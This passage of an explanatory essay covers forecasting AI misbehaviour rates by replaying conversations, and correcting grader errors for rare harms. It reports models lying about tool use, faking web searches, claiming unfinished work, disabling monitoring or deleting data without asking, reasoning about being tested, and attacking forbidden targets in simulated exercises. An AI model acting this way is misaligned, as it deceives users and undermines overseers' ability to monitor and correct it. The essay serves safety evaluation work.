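| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
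| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as forecast. Assuming the same rate as for GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

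The researchers had planned a formal test of simulation against that assumption of no change. For each category, they calculated how improbable the observed number of cases was under each forecast. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test gave no evidence that it was the better method (p = 0.66). Rates changed at least 1.5-fold in 11 categories, and simulation came closer to the actual rate in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine.

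This pattern is less useful before a release, when a developer knows which changes the simulation forecasts but not which rates will actually change. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from the previous model's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those eight got the direction of the change right. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, predicted decreases, but the rates rose.

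The formal test gives most weight to common behaviours. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have had the better average score. After seeing the results, the researchers found that they had entered that category's previous rate as 74 instead of 267.7, a mistake that favoured their own method. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66, but neither value was significant.

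They also corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts. After that, simulation was still better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcome.

### Finding behaviours nobody was tracking

The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the search retrospectively.

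For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the search would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. If so, the search can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour with rates above roughly 0.003%, because a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

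OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Rarer behaviours need other methods, such as deliberate stress tests. A random sample of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

### Errors from the test setup and from changing traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

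- A, the rate when GPT-5.4 continued old conversations with GPT-5.2. This was the forecast.
- B, the rate when GPT-5.4, in the same simulated setting, continued its own conversations from after release.
- C, the actual rate after release.

B and C come from the same traffic, so any difference between them is due to the setting. A and B come from the same setting, so any difference is due to the traffic. The ratios multiply:

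A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the setting must account for an error of at least eightfold in calculator hacking (21 / 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

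The two errors can also cancel. If new traffic halved the true rate and the simulated setting halved the measured one, the forecast would be exactly right, so a single accurate forecast is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

A developer can't calculate B for a new model until after release, but it can check the setting on the current model by simulating that model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its actual rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes this check for GPT-5.5. The median error for forbidden content was 1.2-fold.

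OpenAI also began comparing a new model's simulated rate with the previous model's simulated rate, instead of its actual rate. If the simulated setting distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the factor cancels out. For harassment, GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5 per 100,000 and GPT-5.2's was 37.6, so this method predicted almost no change. The actual rate rose slightly, from 56.0 to 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have predicted a large fall. The correction won't help if the setting affects one model more than the other, which could happen when a new model uses a tool in a new way.

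Improving the simulation can make old forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts with a warning about "sometimes significant biases". By GPT-5.6, the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI said it could not fairly compare those forecasts with actual rates. Developers could avoid this by keeping the old version running until they have checked its forecasts.

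OpenAI developed the method, tested it on its own models, and graded the replies with another of its models. It registered its forecasts and published a correction that weakened its own case, which makes the results more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the conversations are private.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators could run a similar simulation on public conversations. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their transcripts. Williams and colleagues had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post, report the same kind of test with more models. Their figures differ:

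| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Overall accuracy | Average error of 2.44-fold | 95% of forecasts within 11-fold |
| Error with private conversations | Average of 1.75-fold | WildChat's errors 1.86 times as large |
| Misaligned behaviour, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
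| Misaligned behaviour, grader doesn't see it | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

The two figures for overall accuracy are compatible, since one is an average and the other covers all but the worst 5% of forecasts. For the comparisons with private data, Williams and colleagues used recent conversations from before each release as the standard, while Sheahan and Carroll used each model's own conversations. Sheahan and Carroll attribute the remaining differences to the extra models.

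WildChat is more useful for estimating roughly how common a behaviour is than for choosing between similar models. Using it to predict which of two models was better gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The typical error in its estimates is larger than many of the differences between successive models.

Forecasts were worst for six categories connected with *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task with tools. These included lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that it hadn't. Sheahan and Carroll say that the errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. That can't be a comparison of averages on the scale used in the table, where the smallest possible error is 1. The six agentic categories would then average at least 37, and the eight categories of misaligned behaviour that include them would average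 at least 28, not 3.6. A few extreme ratios between very low rates may explain the factor of 37. The agentic categories were also significantly harder to forecast in a separate statistical comparison, so the weakness is real, although its size is unclear.

The age and type of the conversations probably explain much of this weakness. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The sample contains little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to AI systems.

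Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, a tool that creates artificial conversations to test for serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings nearly matched. They caution that common faults, such as invented facts, may determine both rankings. If so, the match is little evidence about rare and severe harm.

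### Whether models recognise the test

A forecast would also be wrong if the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI reports that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

In one check, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a real conversation or a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. Many traditional tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations labelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

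This shows that the transcripts contain clues, but not that a model notices them while working. To check whether it does, the researchers searched the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade the model. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of transcripts from traditional tests, depending on the test. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

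### Simulating tools

Simulations are much harder to make realistic when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other systems hundreds of times in one task. The evaluator usually can't recreate all those systems as they were, and letting an unreleased model act on live ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. In about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, they gave this simulator four kinds of help: the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the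 time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Newer models may need better simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time. In 34 of the test's 54,218 internal coding tasks (0.063%), Astra took an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 73 (0.135%).

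The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness is therefore a less likely explanation for the improvement, though this check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also notes that the original traffic came from several models, so its rate isn't a clean comparison.

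Apollo Research tested Astra for deception in artificial scenarios and found that Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore believes that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Suspecting that it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets in simulated security exercises, and often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated. It may have attacked because it believed nothing real was at stake, in which case the test would overstate the real risk. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits. Evaluators therefore can't assume that test awareness always biases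 a measured harm rate in the same direction.

### Conversations left out of the sample

A forecast covers only the kinds of conversation that had a chance of entering the sample. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, the business product ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and all traffic through the API, the service that lets other companies build on the models. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with file attachments. (The coding tasks in the tool experiments came from a separate sample.)

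These exclusions matter for grouping deployments, because customers like those of the invented company would mostly connect through an API. Suppose the company could replay conversations only from customers who permitted it, and that all 40 high-rate deployments refused. The sample's mean harm rate would be 0.01%, when the true mean is 0.059%. Neither weighting nor drawing more conversations from the other 360 would correct this. The company could instead ask customers who refuse replay to run the grader on their own systems and return only the counts, which would at least show whether their current harm rates differ from the rest.

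### Drift and when to measure again

Even a complete sample goes out of date. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. The change between models was greater only in the categories with the largest variation. Some of the drift may occur because OpenAI adjusts the instructions it gives a model after release.

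Drift can make an ordinary fluctuation look like an effect of the release when someone compares one week of the old model with one week of the new. Drift also affects which past conversations to replay. The researchers had sampled from long periods, and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. Getting as large a sample from a shorter period requires taking a larger share of its conversations. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 covered about seven weeks, so only about 27,000 of them would come from the last week. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about three times in those 27,000, compared with 20 times in the full sample.

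The check on the GPT-5.4 forecasts covered only days 7 to 21 after release, so it provides little evidence about their accuracy several months later, when users may have learned what the model can do and customers may have connected new tools.

Hygienists must also decide how long a measurement remains valid, and some regulations set exact intervals. Under one option in the US standard for silica dust, an employer must measure again within six months if the latest reading was between the action level (half the limit) and the limit, and within three months if it was higher. The employer can stop monitoring after two consecutive readings below the action level, taken at least a week apart. The employer must also reassess exposure whenever a change in process, equipment, staff or working practice could increase it.

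The rule about changes applies most directly to AI and would cover new tools and revised instructions as well as new models. Fixed intervals would have to be much shorter than in a factory because rates can vary so much from week to week. No published study appears to have worked out suitable intervals for AI harm rates.

One way to choose the interval between samples is to estimate how soon a group will have enough conversations to reveal a change that matters. Suppose the company wants to know when a group's harm rate doubles. If it expects 10 harmful conversations in each sample and raises an alarm at 16 or more, it will have a false alarm in about one sample in 20 and will detect a doubling about 84% of the time. A sample large enough to expect 10 harmful conversations requires 2,000 conversations drawn at random from across the 40 high-rate deployments, or 100,000 from across the 360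 others. The company could therefore check the high-rate group 50 times as often for the same amount of grading, which fits the hygienists' practice of monitoring the worst exposures most closely.

### Forecasts for each group

Williams and colleagues sampled conversations uniformly, without sorting them into exposure groups. They mention stratified sampling as future work for tail risks. Uniform sampling draws too few conversations from small groups for a useful forecast. A group with 1% of the traffic would supply about 2,000 of the 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. At a harm rate of 0.05%, we would expect only one of those to be harmful.

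A forecast of the overall mean can also be accurate when harm rates change in opposite directions in different groups. Suppose a new model reduces the harm rate of the invented company's 40 worst deployments from 0.5% to 0.4% but raises that of the other 360 from 0.01% to 0.021%. The total number of harmful conversations would barely change, from 2,360 to about 2,356, so a forecast of no change in the mean would be correct even though the risk had more than doubled for nine customers out of ten.

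The company could replay a separate sample from each exposure group and, after release, compare each group's forecast with its actual rate. This would also show whether the simulation is less realistic for some groups, such as those that rely heavily on tools. Privacy is again an obstacle, because OpenAI removes account-linked identifiers before analysing conversations. The company could label each conversation with its exposure group before removing those identifiers, as long as every group is large enough that the label doesn't identify the customer.

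## How do grading errors distort low harm rates?

Every harm rate estimated so far depends on a grader to decide which conversations are harmful, and the examples have assumed that the grader is always right. Real graders make mistakes, and when harm is rare, a grader that mislabels one in a thousand harmless conversations can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

Two numbers describe the grader's mistakes. The *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of harmful conversations it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Some papers instead give the *specificity*, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

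### How a small error hides a large difference

Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In 10,000 conversations from one deployment, the expected results are:

| | Low-rate deployment | High-rate deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1 | 50 |
| Harmful and flagged | 0.9 | 45 |
| Harmless but flagged | 10 | 10 |
| True harm rate | 0.01% | 0.5% |
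| Measured harm rate | 0.11% | 0.55% |

The true rates differ 50-fold and the measured rates only five-fold. As a formula, the measured rate is

measured = r × θ + f × (1 − θ),

where θ is the true harm rate, r the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Reading more conversations doesn't remove the error. With a million conversations from low-rate deployments, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.103% to 0.115%, which is precise and ten times too high.

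When harm is rare, false positives distort the measured rate far more than missed harms do. If the grader's sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, the measured rate for a deployment with little harm would hardly change, because nearly all its flags are false. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader's instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while requiring a minimum sensitivity.

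Grading errors change the upper tail only slightly, raising the 95th percentile across deployments from 0.5% to 0.55%, but they distort other results much more. All 400 deployments appear to exceed a limit of 0.1%, when only 40 do. The worst 40 appear to cause 36% of the harm instead of 85%. The between-member variance on the log scale falls from 1.38 to 0.24, so a badly mixed group looks much more uniform than it is.

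Grading errors can also put deployments in the wrong group. In the pilot of 40 deployments with 2,000 conversations each, a cutoff of three harmful conversations separated high-rate deployments from the rest. With this grader, about 13 of the 36 low-rate deployments would have three or more flagged conversations. If the company raised the cutoff to six, it would still misclassify about one in 42 low-rate deployments and one in 26 high-rate deployments.

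### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows r and f, it can work backwards from the measured rate. Rearranging the formula gives

measured = f + (r − f) × θ,

and therefore

θ = (measured − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests. For a low-rate deployment, the correction gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / 0.899 = 0.01%, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on model graders, uses the same formula and adds a confidence interval.

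The weak point is the subtraction. For a low-rate deployment, it takes one small number away from another that is almost the same size, so a tiny error in f has a large effect:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate, low-rate deployment | Corrected rate, high-rate deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.021% | 0.51% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 0.010% | 0.50% |
| 0.11% | −0.001% | 0.49% |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in f either doubles the low estimate or reduces it to zero, but changes the high estimate by only about 2%. To know f to within 0.01 points with 95% confidence, the company would need trusted labels for about 384,000 harmless conversations. With 10,000, the margin of error is about 0.06 points, six times the harm rate it wants to measure. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rare violations, and plan Pinterest's validation around the number of harmless items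 that people check.

Rates corrected for grading errors sometimes fall below zero in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended products or films existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated the judge's specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative cases, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Its researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so the cutoff is very uncertain.

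The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing, because a measured rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the production grader reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The grader caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, which suggests that in other batches the true rate was several times the measured one. The researchers treat this estimate as a rough illustration because they hadn't measured the specificity and had counted kinds of defect instead of individual turns.

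A weak grader can make estimates imprecise even for common harms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when r − f is small, the correction divides by a number near zero, which can make the confidence interval very wide.

### When the grader's errors differ between groups

A grader's false-positive rate depends on the content it grades. Experts at Pinterest typically find that the grader's false positives are close to the policy line. Deployments with many borderline conversations will therefore tend to have more false positives, even if they cause no more harm.

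Suppose 36 of the company's 360 low-rate deployments belong to pharmacies, whose customers often ask about drug doses. The grader wrongly flags 0.55% of their harmless conversations, but only 0.05% in the other 324 low-rate deployments. In the 40 high-rate deployments it still flags 0.1%, and the average across all 400 is also 0.1%. The company applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to everyone with that average:

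| Deployments | Measured rate | Corrected with the average | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 pharmacies | 0.56% | 0.51% | 0.01% |
| 324 other low-rate | 0.06% | −0.05% | 0.01% |
| 40 high-rate | 0.55% | 0.50% | 0.5% |

The pharmacies now look as dangerous as the worst 40. The company would restrict customers who had done nothing unusual. If it used these figures to form groups, it would sort deployments partly by how hard they are to grade.

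One precaution is to evaluate a grader by the group where it does worst. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* compared methods by their largest net bias in any one catalogue, which was 0.075 for the model judge and between 0.282 and 0.526 for five alternatives. Errors in opposite directions cancel in net bias, so the judge's 8 false positives and 16 misses changed the overall rate by only 4 points. Such cancelling is unlikely to help when harm is rare, because there are too few harmful conversations for misses to offset the false positives.

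*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which Pinterest reuses one calibration for every group. The system sorts content into buckets by a lightweight model's score and uses a sample labeled by a language model to estimate what share of each bucket belongs to a category, such as recipes. It then applies those shares to about 250 arms of product experiments a day. In roughly 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained the language model's own estimate 92% of the time.

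The audits treat the language model's labels as correct, so they can't reveal mistakes in those labels. The system also overstated the effect of an experiment that filtered out two categories. Their shares fell by 19% and 24% according to the language model's labels, but by 27% and 36% according to the bucket method. Chance may explain part of the gap. These categories made up between 1% and 4% of views, far more than a rare harm would.

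### Multicalibration

A grader can give a score instead of a yes or no. The scores are *calibrated* if, for example, 20% of the conversations scored at 20% are harmful. The company can then estimate a harm rate by averaging the scores.

A grader that is calibrated on average can still misestimate each group's harm rate if the share of correct flags differs between groups. Across all 400 deployments in the pharmacy example, about 35% of flags are correct, so a grader calibrated on all of them would score each flagged conversation at 35%. But only 1.6% of flags are correct in the pharmacies, compared with 82% in the high-rate deployments. Averaging the scores within each group would give both a rate of about 0.20%, when the true rates are 0.01% in the pharmacies and 0.5% in the high-rate deployments.

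*Multicalibration* requires the scores to be right within each group as well. For every score p and every group g, the aim is that

average of (Y − p), over conversations in g with score p, ≈ 0,

where Y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one. The groups can overlap, so a conversation can count as both "pharmacy" and "long". The definition in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) allows more error in smaller groups. A group with 1% of the data can have a mean squared error 100 times the limit for the whole population. Small exposure groups therefore get the weakest guarantee.

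Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate of a rate under *covariate shift*, a change in the mix of inputs that doesn't change how each input relates to its true label. With multicalibration, the overall estimate would stay correct on average even if pharmacies grew from 9% to 50% of the company's traffic. Standard corrections fail in that case because they assume that error rates stay the same across populations.

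In a simulation, the standard methods' bias grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Linder and colleagues also tested the multicalibrated estimate on two real problems: estimating employment rates across US states from census survey data, and classifying political texts from four countries with a language model. They report that it substantially reduced bias in both, but warn that the calibration data should cover the main features on which populations may differ. If the company had no trusted labels from pharmacies, it couldn't expect correct scores for them.

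Neither problem involves harm at rates like 0.01%. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration directly to model graders and reports less bias and better accuracy on five datasets, but the task was to choose the better of two answers. Even an unbiased estimate can be very imprecise. Someone has to check several hundred pharmacy flags to learn that 1.6% of them are correct.

The choice of correction also depends on what a company expects to stay stable. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) distinguishes corrections that assume stable error rates from those that assume a stable relation between score and truth. If a new model reduces harm in the 40 worst deployments from 0.5% to 0.01% and the grader's error rates don't change, the share of flags that are correct falls from 82% to 8%. Scores calibrated on the old model would then be far too high, while Rogan–Gladen estimates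 would still be correct on average. If only the mix of customers changes, multicalibrated scores are the safer choice.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects a large set of machine grades with a small random sample that trusted people have also graded. In its simplest form,

estimate = machine rate in the large set − average of (machine grade − human grade) in the small set.

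If the grader flags 0.55% of conversations, and in the small human-graded set it flags 0.05 percentage points more than the human graders do, the estimate is 0.50%. The company doesn't have to estimate the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. The estimate is right on average even if the grader is bad, as long as the human grades are correct and the small set is a random sample of the same conversations.

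A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the machine:

estimate = human rate in the small set + λ × (machine rate in the large set − machine rate in the small set).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the grader, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method and proves that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The table applies these formulas to the company's grader, assuming 10,000 trusted labels drawn at random and so many machine grades that they add no sampling error.

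| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 0.01% | Standard error at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.010% | 0.071% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.035% | 0.042% |
| PPI | 0.032% | 0.039% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.0096% | 0.036% |

At a harm rate of 0.5%, PPI++ reduces the variance by 74%, so it needs about a quarter as many human labels for the same precision. At 0.01%, ordinary PPI has ten times the variance of the human labels alone, because false positives add more noise than the machine grades remove. PPI++ avoids this by reducing λ to 0.08, but then the machine grades barely reduce the variance. In practice the results at 0.01% would be even worse, since 10,000 labels would contain only about one harmful conversation, too few to estimate either the best λ or the grader's sensitivity.

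Tests on rare outcomes are scarce. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses machine predictions to help choose which items people should label. It reports severe *undercoverage* on the rare events in the ULB dataset, meaning that the confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. A likely reason is that a small sample often contains none of the events that the machine missed, so it doesn't show how wrong the estimate might be.

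Correcting for grading errors is harder with exposure groups, because each group may have only a few trusted labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) examines this situation for related tasks, which can be subgroups or model behaviours. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a company will also need new labels for each new model. PPI++ relies on human grades of that model's replies, whereas a Rogan–Gladen calibration can be reused if the grader makes the same errors on the old and new models.

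### How Pinterest checks its grader

Each grader must pass a test before Pinterest uses its results. Policy experts label a *gold set* of items, and the grader has to agree closely enough with their labels. Pinterest also compares the grader's estimated rate with a human estimate, which is based on the majority vote of three reviewers per item.

After launch, people recheck a random subset of each day's sample. This subset comes from the same weighted sampling design as the main sample, so its error rates apply to views. A convenience sample could give the wrong rates if, for example, the most-viewed items were also the hardest to judge. Pinterest also retests the grader on fresh gold sets, in case the policy, the content or the underlying model has changed.

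Dobi and colleagues compared several graders with a single trained reviewer who was not a policy expert. These are the differences in one policy area, in percentage points:

| Grader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three model grades | −5.0 | −2.7 |

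No rate can be negative, so the single reviewer's false-positive rate must have been at least 2.7%. At that rate, false positives would far outnumber real harms if the true harm rate were 0.01%. The reviewer's rate would be lower on ordinary traffic, which probably contains far fewer borderline items than gold sets do. The table also shows that one person's judgement is a poor substitute for the truth. Reviewers who can see the machine's verdict may also lean toward it, a weakness that *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges in its own labels.

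Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between machine and human grades is nearly as large as the changes it wants to detect. The invented company would meet the first condition in every deployment, since false positives make up 18% of the measured rate even in its worst ones.

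Grading errors inflate estimates of low rates, so Pinterest checks a sudden rise before accepting it as real. It grades the same items again and has experts review those that most influence the estimate.

### Detection limits in hygiene

Occupational hygienists have a similar problem when they measure very low exposures. A laboratory may find traces of a substance even on a clean filter, so it analyses some unused filters, called blanks, and subtracts their average from the sample readings. Below a certain level, called the *detection limit*, it can't distinguish a sample from a blank.

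An evaluator can calculate a comparable detection limit for a grader. In a deployment with no harm, the grader would flag about 10 of 10,000 conversations on average, and would flag 16 or more about one time in 20. The expected number of flags reaches 16 only when the true harm rate is about 0.07%. A rate of 0.01% is therefore well below the detection limit for this grader and number of conversations, even if the company knows the false-positive rate exactly.

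The comparison with a laboratory is weaker for measuring the background. A chemist knows that a blank filter is clean because nobody exposed it. A company can't be sure that a conversation is harmless until a trusted person has read it, and the conversations it checks have to resemble the ones it is measuring, as the pharmacy example shows. A chemist can also prepare a filter with a known amount of dust, whereas experts can disagree about whether a reply was harmful. A laboratory result below the detection limit at least means that exposure was low, but a grader that flags nothing may be missing most of the harm, as in *Catching One in Five*.

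### Dividing the budget

The company has to choose between grading more conversations by machine and paying people for more trusted labels. Pinterest's machine labels cost about 95% less than human ones, so one human label costs as much as about 20 machine labels. For PPI, the variance has the form

A/n + B/m,

where n is the number of machine grades, m is the number of trusted labels, and A and B depend on the harm rate and the grader. If a trusted label costs c times as much as a machine grade, the best ratio is

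n/m = √(c × A/B).

For the high-rate deployments, with c = 20, this gives about 8.5 machine grades per trusted label. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many trusted labels a study needs when the number of machine grades is fixed. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the choice to several graders with different prices.

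When harm is very rare, trusted labels on randomly chosen conversations are a poor use of money because nearly all of them go to harmless conversations that the grader has already passed. Having people check every flag, a form of stratified sampling by the grader's verdict, is usually better. In the pilot of 80,000 conversations, the grader would raise about 122 flags. After reading them, people would confirm an average of 0.2 harms in each low-rate deployment and nine in each high-rate one, almost as clear a separation as a perfect grader would give.

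Suppose the company's budget for its low-rate deployments would cover the cost of a million machine grades. If it spends the whole budget on human labels for randomly chosen conversations, it can label 50,000, of which about five would be harmful, giving a relative error of about 45%. If it instead grades by machine and has people check every flag, it can cover about 979,000 conversations with 1,070 human labels and would confirm about 88 harms, with a relative error of about 11%.

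The second estimate leaves out the harms that the grader missed. The company can correct for them by dividing the estimate by the grader's sensitivity, which it must measure on harmful conversations found another way, such as through complaints or random human review. If it tests the grader only on harms that the grader itself found, the sensitivity will look close to 100%.

Random human review of unflagged conversations is the most direct way to find what the grader misses, but it works much better where harm is common. If the company spent half its budget reviewing 25,000 unflagged conversations from low-rate deployments, it would most likely find no harm, and could conclude only that the rate of missed harm was below 0.012%, by the rule of three. The same number of conversations from high-rate deployments would contain about 13 missed harms. The company should do most of this review in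 its high-rate deployments, and use a smaller sample elsewhere to look for kinds of harm that the grader misses only there.
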